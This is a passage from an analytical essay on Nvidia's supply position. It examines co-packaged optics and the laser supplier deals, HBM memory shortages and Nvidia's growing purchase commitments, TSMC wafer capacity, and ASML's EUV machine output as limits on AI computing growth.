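Electrical signals weaken as they travel along copper, and they weaken faster when the wire carries more data per second. At the speeds of current AI systems, a plain copper cable works over a metre or two, which is enough to connect the 72 processors inside one of Nvidia's racks but not to reach a rack across the hall. Stronger electronics can push the signal a little further, but they use more power and produce more heat.

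Data centres therefore use optical fibre for longer links. Usually a plug-in module at the edge of a network switch turns the electrical signal into light. But the signal must first cross the switch's circuit board, and at high speeds the electronics that clean it up use a lot of power. A large AI data centre has a great many of these modules.

Silicon photonics uses chip-factory tools to make silicon parts that guide light and encode data on it. Co-packaged optics puts those parts in the same package as the switch chip, so the electrical signal travels a much shorter distance before it becomes light. Converge Digest explains that optical links can carry more data between processors in different racks and halls while using less power per bit. Nvidia introduced two families of switches with co-packaged optics in March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $4B in co-packaged optics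 suppliers Lumentum, Coherent* (2026).

COUPE, short for compact universal photonic engine, is TSMC's version of the component that converts between electricity and light. It stacks an electronic die on a photonic one. In July 2026 Wei said TSMC had started production and would increase it, and that he expected COUPE to become fairly important in the next few years. Huang told Patel that Nvidia had worked with TSMC on COUPE and "built up an entire supply chain" around TSMC.

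The lasers in that chain come from outside TSMC. Silicon is very poor at producing light, so specialised factories make them from other materials, such as indium phosphide. Lumentum and Coherent, two American companies, make lasers for co-packaged optics. A shortage at either could delay a switch even if TSMC had made every other part on time.

Testing can slow production too. Huang mentioned double-sided probing, in which a machine tests the electrical connections on one side of a wafer and the optical ones on the other. The manufacturer can then discard faulty parts before packaging them with an expensive chip.

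### The deals with Lumentum and Coherent

On 2 March 2026 Nvidia announced that it would invest $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent. The Lumentum agreement also includes a "multibillion purchase commitment" and rights to future capacity for advanced laser components, according to Nvidia. Lumentum will use the investment for research, operations and expansion, including a new factory in the United States. NVIDIA (2026) describes similar terms for Coherent, with access and capacity rights that cover optical networking products as well as lasers. Both agreements are nonexclusive, so the suppliers can still sell to Nvidia's competitors.

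SiliconANGLE treated the promised purchases as part of the $2 billion, but Nvidia's announcements list them separately. Coherent's law firm, Willkie (2026), confirms that Nvidia paid Coherent $2 billion in cash for 7,788,161 new shares, or about $257 each, so the purchases are additional. Together the two investments cost Nvidia about 5% of one quarter's revenue at the time, which is a small amount if they prevent a laser shortage from delaying its systems.

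Huang spoke of investments "over the last several years", but Nvidia had announced these two investments only six weeks before the interview. He may have been counting earlier work together, since Tom's Hardware quotes a Coherent statement describing a 20-year relationship. But the large sums came a year after Nvidia introduced the switches that need the lasers. That is earlier than the rush to expand CoWoS, which started when customers were already waiting, but "years in advance" is a generous description.

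The money has not prevented a shortage so far, either. An analyst on TSMC's October call said networking lasers were in tight supply, according to 张's transcript. The deals are mostly for future capacity, so it would be unfair to expect them to have ended the shortage within seven months. For now, they are evidence that Nvidia saw the shortage coming and paid to reduce it.

### Who gets to use the new capacity

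Huang presented this as good for the whole industry. He said Nvidia had invented "a whole bunch of technology" for silicon photonics and licensed the patents to suppliers to keep the supply chain "nice and open". If that is right, a competitor that wants co-packaged optics would find suppliers that already know how to make them and are licensed to do so. Nvidia would have paid for some of the development its rivals need.

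Huang did not tell Patel what the licences allow. They could let a supplier use the technology for every customer, or only for parts it sells to Nvidia. The word "open" suggests the former, but Nvidia would need licences in either case, because it owns no factories and has to license its inventions to whoever manufactures them.

Williams, in *Nvidia photonics investment backs Coherent and Lumentum*, reads the deals as "a clear attempt to lock down future interconnect capacity". The capacity rights support this reading, because with them Nvidia has bought a place in the queue for parts. A patent licence lets a supplier make a part, but it doesn't give Nvidia's rivals a place in that queue.

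Even so, rivals could end up with more lasers than before. Suppose a factory makes 100 lasers a month, and half go to Nvidia. With Nvidia's money, the owner builds a second line that makes another 100. If Nvidia takes 80 of the new lasers, its rivals' supply rises from 50 to 70, although their share of the total falls from half to about a third. If Nvidia takes all 100, the rivals still have 50, which may be far too few if their needs have doubled.

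The effect on Nvidia's rivals also depends on whether the laser makers would have expanded without Nvidia. If not, Nvidia's priority takes little from its rivals, because the extra lasers would never have existed. But demand for optical parts was already rising, and other large buyers could have financed a factory too. If the laser makers would have expanded anyway, Nvidia has claimed lasers early that its competitors might otherwise have bought.

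Huang's case is stronger for COUPE than for the lasers. TSMC makes COUPE and has a strong incentive to sell it widely, and Wei spoke of demand from AI data centres in general, not from Nvidia alone. With lasers, Nvidia holds written rights to future output and owns shares in both suppliers. Because the agreements are nonexclusive, rivals may also buy lasers, but they aren't guaranteed any particular quantity. While lasers remain scarce, a competitor with a good switch design and the legal right to every patent it needs could still have to wait for Nvidia's order to ship first.

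## Memory and the growth of Nvidia's purchase commitments

Nvidia has promised to spend far more on memory than the $4 billion it invested in two laser makers. Its supply commitments rose by $160 billion between April and July 2026, mainly because of memory, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. This looks like the best case for Patel's theory, because only three companies make the kind of memory Nvidia needs, and Nvidia has ordered it years ahead. But the shortage that makes those orders valuable has also raised Nvidia's costs.

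### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers, which stores each bit as an electric charge. Manufacturers print DRAM on silicon wafers, much as TSMC prints processors. For HBM, they also etch thousands of narrow holes through the silicon and fill them with copper so signals can travel vertically. They grind the wafer thinner than a human hair, cut it into chips, and stack eight, 12 or 16 of them on a base chip that communicates with the processor.

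The stack can move far more data at once than ordinary memory. A standard module in a PC has 64 data connections, while a stack of HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, has 2,048. The extra connections matter because a processor running a large AI model has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over.

This design uses more silicon per bit than ordinary memory. The copper columns and the wide connection take up room that could have held memory cells. Manufacturers also discard more chips, because one bad layer usually ruins the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of surviving the stacking, only about 78% of the stacks will work. Micron has said that HBM3E, the previous generation, takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and that HBM4 would need more. The usual estimate is therefore three to four times.

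Nvidia announced its Rubin processor with 288 gigabytes of HBM. A rack of 72 would hold about 20,700 gigabytes, as much as about 1,300 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. At three times as much silicon per gigabyte as laptop memory, the rack's HBM takes enough silicon to make memory for about 3,900 laptops.

The ratio also ties the price of HBM to the price of ordinary memory. Suppose a wafer can produce either three units of ordinary memory or one unit of HBM. If ordinary memory sells for $100 a unit, the manufacturer needs more than $300 for the HBM, because it also has to pay for the stacking. If ordinary memory rises to $200, the HBM has to sell for more than $600, or the manufacturer would earn more by making ordinary memory. A shortage of laptop memory can therefore make Nvidia's next HBM contract more expensive.

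### Three suppliers, and Huang's early approach to Micron

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM largely because they outlasted most other makers of DRAM, a business that has long swung between shortage and glut. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, after which Micron bought Elpida. A newcomer would have to spend billions of dollars on a factory, learn to make competitive DRAM and stack it, and get a customer to approve the result. Even Samsung struggled through 2024 and much of 2025 to get its HBM3E accepted by Nvidia. China's CXMT makes ordinary DRAM, but American export rules limit the equipment it can buy.

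Memory makers are hard to talk into building factories because they have lived through several gluts. Huang told Patel that Micron was one of the companies he had persuaded early. If his account to Fridman is right, memory makers took the risk in about the spring of 2023, which was a bad time to ask because prices had collapsed. Micron lost $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended that August.

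Micron's later announcements fit Huang's account. In February 2024, the company said it had started volume production of HBM3E for Nvidia's H200 processor. But Micron had its own reasons to agree. It was well behind SK Hynix in HBM, and demand for HBM was growing while the rest of Micron's business was in trouble. Huang may have persuaded Micron to move sooner or build more, but it is much less likely that Micron would have ignored HBM without him.

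In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, Huang recalled people asking why a chip company was working with memory suppliers, and said they now understood that it was "really quite genius". He also joked that a company's share price could double the day after he had dinner with its managers.

SemiAnalysis thinks that memory makers favour Nvidia over other customers in both supply and price. They have good reasons to, because Nvidia buys in enormous quantities, commits for years at a time, and is likely to need even more memory for its next generation of systems. A memory maker that annoyed Nvidia could lose its place in that generation to one of its two rivals. Nvidia doesn't publish what it pays each supplier, so outsiders can't check the size of any discount. Even a favoured customer can face a large price increase if other customers' prices rise by more.

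### The shortage of 2026

AI companies created the shortage in two ways. They bought HBM, which took wafers away from ordinary memory, and bought large amounts of ordinary memory for their servers. Nvidia does both. Its Vera processors, which work alongside the Rubin chips, use the type of low-power memory found in phones. Memory makers could not respond quickly because they had invested cautiously after the losses of 2023.

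In January 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 55% to 60% in one quarter, and it then raised the forecast. By August, Kress was telling investors about "extreme pricing conditions in memory". She said price increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations and that prices were heading even higher into 2027.

Consumers felt the shortage early. In December 2025 Micron said it would stop selling memory to the public under its Crucial brand to supply its larger customers better. Two months later, Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* warned that supply constraints would hurt its gaming business in the following quarter and beyond. By the summer, Nvidia was reporting that high prices for memory and whole systems had slowed sales of consumer PCs. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled over the year to that quarter, while revenue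 from the division that includes PCs grew 27%. When memory is scarce, a company has an incentive to put it in the products that earn the most.

Buyers of AI systems are paying more too. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that suppliers had told some customers to expect AI server prices to rise by more than 15% because of memory costs. Cloud companies can pass some of this on to the businesses that rent their machines, but people replacing laptops, who are in effect competing with data centres for the same wafers, have to bear the higher memory costs themselves.

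Kress told investors that the AI buildout was driving much of the memory scarcity. She argued that this made expensive memory different from an ordinary rise in costs, since it was a symptom of the demand behind Nvidia's own growth. Her explanation of the cause is fair, but it also means that Nvidia's memory will tend to be most expensive when Nvidia wants the most of it.

Nvidia's orders have not secured enough supply to meet demand, either. In August, Kress said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that fiscal year, in January 2028. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that she raised the growth forecast to 75% in November. If demand were still high enough to double revenue, the shortfall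 would be about $106 billion in sales that year.

Memory may not be the part that limits those sales. When an analyst asked Huang in August to rank the worst shortages, he said only that "our entire supply chain is challenged". He had a commercial reason to be vague, since a supplier that knows it is the tightest bottleneck can ask for a higher price.

### From $50.3 billion to $390 billion

Nvidia's supply commitments grew nearly eightfold in a year. They rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Nvidia's commentary for January confirms the later figure. They then reached $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July, according to Nvidia's July commentary. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) and *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (Schilling) both report $390 billion for October.

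The table compares each total with Nvidia's cost of revenue, which is what it spent to produce the goods it sold that quarter. The October cost is calculated from the gross margin of 74.8% and the revenue of $115.844 billion given by Blackwood (2026) in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of revenue in the quarter | Quarters of cost covered |
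|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| 25 January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $17.0 billion | 5.6 |
| 26 April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| 26 July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| 25 October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

These totals cover manufacturing, long-term supplies of parts, and capacity that Nvidia has reserved at its suppliers. They exclude its existing inventory, which was worth $31.6 billion in July, as well as its agreements to rent cloud computing, its data-centre leases and its promised investments in other companies. Larger figures in the press usually include some of these. Shilov's article, for instance, gives $540 billion for Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers together.

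More detail on the October figure was delayed. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Nvidia, which usually files its full quarterly report on the day of its results, would instead file it in the coming weeks.

By 26 July, little more than three months after Patel cited SemiAnalysis's forecast of $250 billion, Nvidia's purchase commitments had passed that figure. SemiAnalysis was right that they would grow and, if anything, too cautious.

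Part of the growth must reflect higher prices, though. If the price of memory doubles, an order for the same quantity adds twice as much to Nvidia's commitments. The dollar totals therefore exaggerate how much more memory Nvidia has secured. Outsiders can't work out by how much, because the company has not said what share of the $160 billion rise between April and July came from higher prices.

The commitments have also become longer. In October 2025 Nvidia expected to pay substantially all of the $50.3 billion by the end of fiscal 2027, about 15 months later. Of the $279 billion in July 2026, $92 billion was due by the same date, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion after that. Nearly all of the July total was therefore due by January 2029, although Kress has said that some agreements run to the end of the decade. Unless Nvidia adds to its orders for later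 years, a rival that can wait until then will face much less competition from existing contracts.

The figure for fiscal 2028 is low compared with what Nvidia plans to make. At the margin Kress forecast in August, that year's expected $740 billion of sales would cost roughly $204 billion to produce, so in July Nvidia had firm orders for less than half of that cost. It would have had some stock to carry over, and it has ordered much more since. Its commitments rose by $111 billion between July and October, even as it paid off old orders. If half of the $92 billion fell due in those three months, Nvidia must have placed about $157 billion of new orders.

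### How long $390 billion would last

At the time of the interview, Nvidia had $95.2 billion in commitments and a quarterly cost of revenue of $17.0 billion, so its commitments equaled about 5.6 quarters of production. By October they equaled 13.4 quarters, or more than three years. The comparison is rough, because cost of revenue includes some things Nvidia doesn't buy from suppliers, and some commitments pay for capacity instead of parts. Even so, Nvidia's commitments have grown much faster than its production.

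The 13.4-quarter figure assumes Nvidia keeps producing at October's rate. If it grows as planned, it would use up the parts much sooner. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter and a gross margin of 71% to 72%. Its costs would then be about $37 billion, which leaves $353 billion of the commitments. Fiscal 2028 would use another $204 billion, leaving $149 billion. Even if growth then stopped and costs stayed at $51 billion a quarter, the rest would last less than three quarters. The whole $390 billion would therefore cover just under eight quarters.

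That makes the position look far more reasonable, provided the growth happens. Kress told analysts in August that the supply commitments gave the company confidence in its forecast. But the commitments are sensible because of the forecast, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

If revenue instead fell by half and stayed there, $390 billion would cover almost seven years of production, and much of the memory Nvidia had ordered would be out of date long before it was needed. Nvidia has already had to write off orders for the H20 when it lost the market for that product. It is also relying on future sales to pay for most of the parts, because in July it had $56.6 billion in cash and marketable securities, about a fifth of what it had promised suppliers.

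Nvidia's orders are valuable to memory makers because they shift some of the risk of another glut to Nvidia.

### What the shortage costs Nvidia

The forecast fall in gross margin to 71–72% would be Nvidia's first clear loss from expensive memory. Its margin had stayed close to 75% for the three previous quarters. In November 2025, the company aimed to keep it in the mid-70s throughout the next financial year despite rising prices for memory and other parts, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. The new forecast would put the full-year margin at about 74%, so Nvidia would roughly meet its aim, but only because the lower margin affects just the last quarter.

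Kress had warned of this in August, blaming memory prices. She said margins would be lowest in the fourth quarter, then settle at 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, once Nvidia's own price increases took effect. The November forecast matched hers.

The change of product may also explain some of the fall. Vera Rubin only started shipping in the third quarter, and manufacturers often earn less on a new system until they learn to build it efficiently. Blackwood points out that Nvidia's racks combine processors, memory, networking and other parts with different costs, so its margin can change with the mix of products it sells. But Kress named memory as the reason, and she would have had little to gain by blaming a supplier for temporary trouble with a new product.

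She may also have been cautious. She had forecast a third-quarter margin between 73.5% and 74.5%, and NVIDIA reported 74.8%. The fourth quarter could also turn out better than expected.

The fall in gross margin from 74.8% to 71.5% would cost Nvidia about $4.3 billion in one quarter on revenue of $130 billion. That quarter has an extra week, which hides part of the effect. Nvidia made gross profit of about $6.7 billion a week in the third quarter, and its forecast for the fourth implies about $6.6 billion a week, so higher costs would absorb all of the small rise in weekly revenue.

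So memory makers do seem to be taking part of the profit this winter. It is less clear whether they will keep taking it from Nvidia, because gross margin is a percentage and can fall even when profit in dollars doesn't. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, for a profit of $75. If more expensive memory adds $3.50 to the cost and Nvidia can't change its price straight away, its profit drops to $71.50 and its margin to 71.5%, as in the fourth-quarter forecast. If it then raises the price by $3.50, its profit returns to $75 and its margin rises to about 72.5%, the middle of the range that Kress gave for fiscal 2028.

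On those numbers, Nvidia would bear the extra cost briefly and its customers would pay it from then on. The real figures will be messier, because memory prices are still rising and Nvidia is changing its product mix. Nvidia could even make more money per system than before. If it raised its prices by 15%, about as much as Futurum Group reports for some AI servers, a 72.5% margin would give it more than $83 of profit on the same system. Shilov confirms that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its prices for fiscal 2028, and customers who can't get enough systems would find it hard to refuse.

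Memory makers are therefore getting a larger share of what the world spends on AI computing, but after this winter most of the increase may come from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia would lose a lasting part of its profit only if memory prices rose faster than it could raise its own, or if customers started buying less.

Nvidia has not disclosed whether its memory agreements fix prices as well as quantities. If they had fixed the price of all the memory it needed, the price increases would hardly have surprised it as much as Kress said they did. Nvidia might have signed many of the contracts too late to avoid the increases, since it made its largest known additions to its commitments after April, when memory was already expensive. It might also have agreed to prices that move with the market. Either way, its commitments have protected it better against memory shortages than against higher prices.

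## Wafers, lithography machines and electricity: how long shortages last

Nvidia's orders hold rivals back only while parts are scarce, so the strength of its supply position depends on how long shortages last. Patel asked Huang how Nvidia could keep doubling its sales when it was already the biggest customer for N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre family of processes. He pointed out that processors and memory both depend on EUV machines, which print the finest chip patterns, and asked how anyone could make twice as many every year. Huang told him that no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years.

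Huang said all of it was easy to do within two or three years, as long as suppliers could see the demand. "Once you can build one, you can build ten," he said, adding that a company that can build ten can build a million.

By contrast, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, had told the podcast a month earlier that he expected EUV machines to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He didn't think money or persuasion could quickly change that.

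### How EUV machines work, and why only ASML makes them

Chipmakers print circuits with light. They coat a wafer with a chemical that changes where light strikes it, project one layer's pattern onto the wafer, and etch the pattern or fill it with material. A 3-nanometre processor has about 70 of these layers, each lined up with the one below to within a few nanometres. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. The older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. About 20 of the 70 layers need EUV.

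EUV light is hard to make and handle. A laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin, first to flatten them and then to heat them until they give off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The pattern and the wafer sit on separate stages, which accelerate in opposite directions at several times the acceleration of gravity and must stay aligned to about a nanometre.

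Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, dropped out of EUV, while ASML spent about two decades and billions of euros on it. Intel, Samsung and TSMC provided some of the money. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s, but needed most of the decade to make the machines fast and reliable enough for mass production. A newcomer would have to go through the same process. Dylan Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not to be making many of them.

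ASML also relies on specialists who would be hard to replace. Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors, and Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on them. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer and reassembles them there, which takes many months.

A chip factory takes longer to build than a lithography machine. The two or three years Huang allows are enough to put up the building, but TSMC then needs another year or two to reach full output. A chipmaker can meet his deadline if it is already building when the orders arrive, but TSMC started late.

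### The shortage of N3 wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would use just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. Those shares include the central processors and networking chips in AI systems. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* attributes the 86% to AI accelerators alone, which overstates their share. An estimate that AI used about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025 is consistent with both numbers because it covers more processes than N3.

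Demand for N3 wafers rose suddenly. From 2023, N3 was used mostly for chips in phones and personal computers, with Apple as a leading customer. Then Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to it at around the same time, and AMD was already using it. The processors and network switches in Nvidia's new racks also need N3 wafers.

TSMC couldn't respond by buying more machines because chipmaking equipment has to stand in a cleanroom, a factory floor with almost no dust in the air, and TSMC's cleanrooms were full. Chiam and colleagues expected the company to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, and to move some manufacturing steps to other factories. Even so, they thought TSMC would be unable to fully meet demand for the next two years.

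They partly blame TSMC's caution. The AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment didn't exceed its previous peak until 2025. A factory started that year would open in 2027 or 2028.

The SemiAnalysis study's two years end in the spring of 2028, which is within Huang's limit, although the study is often taken as evidence against him. It doesn't cover later years. Its figures for AI's share of N3 are a bigger problem for him. So far, AI's supply of N3 wafers has grown faster than N3 production because AI chips have displaced phone chips. If N3 output grows 30% in 2027, the rise in AI's share from 60% to 86% would give AI about 1.9 times as many wafers as in 2026. If output grew another 30% in 2028, AI would get only about 1.5 times as many as in 2027, even if it took all of the output.

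AI chips can also move to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, but phone makers are moving there too. In the meantime, phone makers can give up only some of their N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers to AI in 2026 would allow about 700,000 more Rubin processors, if Nvidia could also get the memory and packaging.

TSMC has responded much as Huang said a supplier would. It plans to invest at least 50% more in 2026 than the roughly $40 billion Dylan Patel gives for 2025. But much of the new factory space will open in 2028 or later, which fits TSMC's October forecast of tighter supply in 2027.

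### Dylan Patel's ceiling for 2030

Dylan Patel's calculation starts from a gigawatt of AI computing. The industry measures large amounts of computing by the electricity they need, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. He then works out how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips:

1. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips, 6,000 of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 of memory.
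2. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year.
4. A gigawatt a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.
5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to a little over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to around 700.
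6. Dividing 700 by three and a half gives 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

Dylan Patel's 200-gigawatt figure assumes that every EUV machine in the world works only on AI. Some would still make chips for phones and laptops, so the figure may be too high. It may also be too low, because it doesn't account for ASML continuing to make the machines faster. Patel said 200 gigawatts is plenty for any one company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that total.

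By the same arithmetic, a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers in 2026, about 109,000, would be enough for only two gigawatts.

Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, and a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. This helps Huang's case, since AI companies could pay ASML far more than they do now with little effect on their total costs. Dylan Patel replies that Zeiss can't train specialists in a few months, and that ASML's suppliers have been through too many booms and busts to build for a forecast they find hard to believe. He thinks each company in the chain builds a little less than its customer asks for, so the shortfall grows with every step away from the AI developers.

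### ASML's expansion since the interview

Three months after Huang's interview, ASML (2026) said it would raise its capacity for standard EUV machines, which was around 65 in 2026, by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts these increases to 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML plans the same percentage increases for its most advanced DUV machines, which TSMC needs for most of the other layers.

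Dylan Patel had expected ASML to reach a little over 100 by the end of the decade, and only with a very aggressive expansion. If the 2028 plan goes ahead, ASML will get there about two years earlier. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), it can do so without new cleanrooms, by using its existing space better.

By October, ASML said even its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and it was studying a further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Customers were eager to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

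Huang told Patel that he didn't always need to talk to ASML himself, because "if I can convince TSMC, ASML will be convinced". That seems to be roughly what happened, though every large chipmaker was asking for more machines, so Huang can't take all the credit. His claim that the machines are easy to multiply was much less accurate. Going from 65 to 110 machines in two years is an increase of 69%, while the yearly doubling Patel asked about would mean 260 machines in 2028.

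The extra machines also raise the ceiling for 2030 surprisingly little. If chipmakers started 2026 with 275 EUV machines, and ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there, the total in 2030 would be about 755, enough for roughly 215 gigawatts instead of 200. If ASML kept growing by 30% a year until 2030, the ceiling would be nearly 250 gigawatts. Both estimates are slightly high, because a machine delivered late in 2030 won't make many chips that year. Each year's machines add to a large existing stock, so even a big change in production takes years to have much effect.

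The ceiling is also well above what the industry builds now. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add 43 gigawatts of AI computing in 2027. If AI gets half of the EUV machines' time, the limit in 2030 is about 108 gigawatts. Demand growing 30% a year from 2027 would reach 94 gigawatts in 2030, still below that limit. Demand doubling every year would reach 172 gigawatts in 2029, passing the limit a year early. Dylan Patel's warning therefore depends at least as much on how fast demand grows as on ASML's output.

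### Time to build, and time until the shortage ends

Huang treated the time needed to add capacity as the time a shortage lasts. The two would be the same if demand stayed constant while factories were being built. In that case, a supplier meeting only half of demand could double its output in three years and end the shortage.

Demand for AI chips has grown. Suppose it doubles every year while capacity grows by 30% a year, starting from a year when the two are equal.

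| Years later | Demand | Capacity | Demand divided by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

After three years, capacity has more than doubled, but even if every factory opened on time, customers want 3.6 times as much as suppliers can make. The assumed growth of 30% a year is not unfairly low. Based on 275 machines at the start of 2026 and ASML's planned deliveries, the world's stock of EUV machines grows by about 25% a year until 2028.

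For many individual parts, Huang's two or three years is a good estimate of how long it takes to add capacity. In October 2026 Nvidia announced deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, and the new capacity will arrive one to two years later, in 2027 and 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). But a company can multiply its output several times and still leave customers short, as has already happened with CoWoS packaging.

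Huang's later remarks suggest a longer shortage. In September he told the journalist Ezra Klein that supply would eventually overtake demand, as it does in every market, but not in the next two or three years, 华尔街见闻 reports. A month later, on the technology-investing podcast BG2, he said that every customer was getting much less than it needed and that the gap would be hard to narrow over the next few years, according to 张. These remarks fit what he told Patel only if he meant that after each bottleneck is fixed, another replaces it or the same one returns when demand rises.

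A shortage can also end much sooner than new factories can be built. If customers cut their orders, suppliers can have spare capacity within months, as memory makers did in 2022 and 2023. Huang told Klein that he expects a period of "digestion" when supply exceeds demand, but not a permanent decline. A rival waiting for wafers could then get them, but it would be selling its new chip while customers were buying less.

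Nvidia's advantage therefore lasts as long as demand grows faster than supply, even after the next factory opens. Nvidia has some influence over whether that happens. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, argues that Nvidia is contributing to the shortages by using its money to turn demand into sales.

### Whether better chips can fill the gap

Huang also told Patel that Nvidia gets more computing out of each chip every generation, so his plan for meeting demand doesn't depend only on new factories. He put the improvement at 10 to 20 times, and at 30 to 50 times between Hopper and Blackwell, two successive generations of Nvidia's processors.

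In the example above, efficiency would have to improve by about 54% a year to close the gap. Even Huang's lowest figure is far higher. If the amount of work for AI were fixed, a couple of new generations of chips would be enough to do all of it, and factories would sit idle.

But customers already know that the new chips are better, and they still want more than Nvidia can supply. A cloud company that orders a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks has already included their efficiency in its plans, so the orders Nvidia can't fill are demand that remains even with the more efficient chips. AI chips have become far more efficient since 2023, and over the same period the shortage has spread from packaging to wafers and memory.

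In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Dylan Patel says he expects computing power to stay scarce even as AI gets cheaper to run. He estimates that the cost of running AI at a given quality falls about 60-fold each year, 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. But he argues that each better model can do more useful work than the last, and that the amount of that work grows faster than the supply of chips. He thinks the largest savings come from designing the model, the software and the hardware together, according to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*.

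Huang made a similar argument on BG2. He said he wanted intelligence to become between two and 20 times cheaper every year, because usage would grow by more than enough to make up for the lower price. Nvidia therefore has good reason to welcome efficiency, but there is also good reason to doubt that efficiency will end the shortage.

His answer better addresses another of Patel's questions, whether the growth of AI computing would have to slow down. If wafer supply grows by 30% in a year and each wafer provides three times as much computing, the total nearly quadruples, but customers could still be on a waiting list.

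### Going back to 7 nanometres

Near the end of the interview, Patel asked whether Nvidia could get around the wafer shortage by putting a modern design on an older TSMC process if the newest factories couldn't keep up. TSMC's older factories can make 7-nanometre chips mostly or entirely with DUV machines.

Huang said it wasn't necessary to go back to an older process. Each new generation also brings better packaging, number formats and system design, he said, and redoing all of that for an older process would take more research than anyone could afford. But he said that if capacity were never going to grow again, he would use 7 nanometres "in a heartbeat".

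Dwarkesh Patel had put the same idea to Dylan Patel in March, with numbers. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion calculations a second in a common number format, while a Blackwell chip performs a little over 1,000 trillion. That threefold difference seems small enough to make up with more chips, especially since some of it comes from better design.

Dylan Patel thought this comparison left out the movement of data between chips. A large model runs on many chips at once, sometimes more than a hundred, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. Smaller transistors fit more computing onto each chip, so less data has to leave it. Nvidia could use some, but not all, of its newer ideas at 7 nanometres. Patel considered a return to the old process unlikely, but possible if computing became valuable enough to justify the higher cost and power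 use.

Huang's position here is a little awkward because he had played down small transistors earlier in the interview. While arguing that Chinese companies could do well without the latest factories, he said that better transistors accounted for an improvement of only about 75% between Hopper and Blackwell. If so, a good modern design at 7 nanometres might be quite useful.

The better objection is that a new 7-nanometre chip could arrive too late. Nvidia would need to pull engineers away from its next products, and the chip might take a couple of years to design and test. By then, on Huang's forecast, new factories would be opening and nobody would want it. His refusal makes sense if wafers are scarce for only two or three years, but the case for starting the chip now is much stronger if Dylan Patel is right that the worst shortage will come in 2028 or 2029.

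### Electricity, buildings and skilled trades

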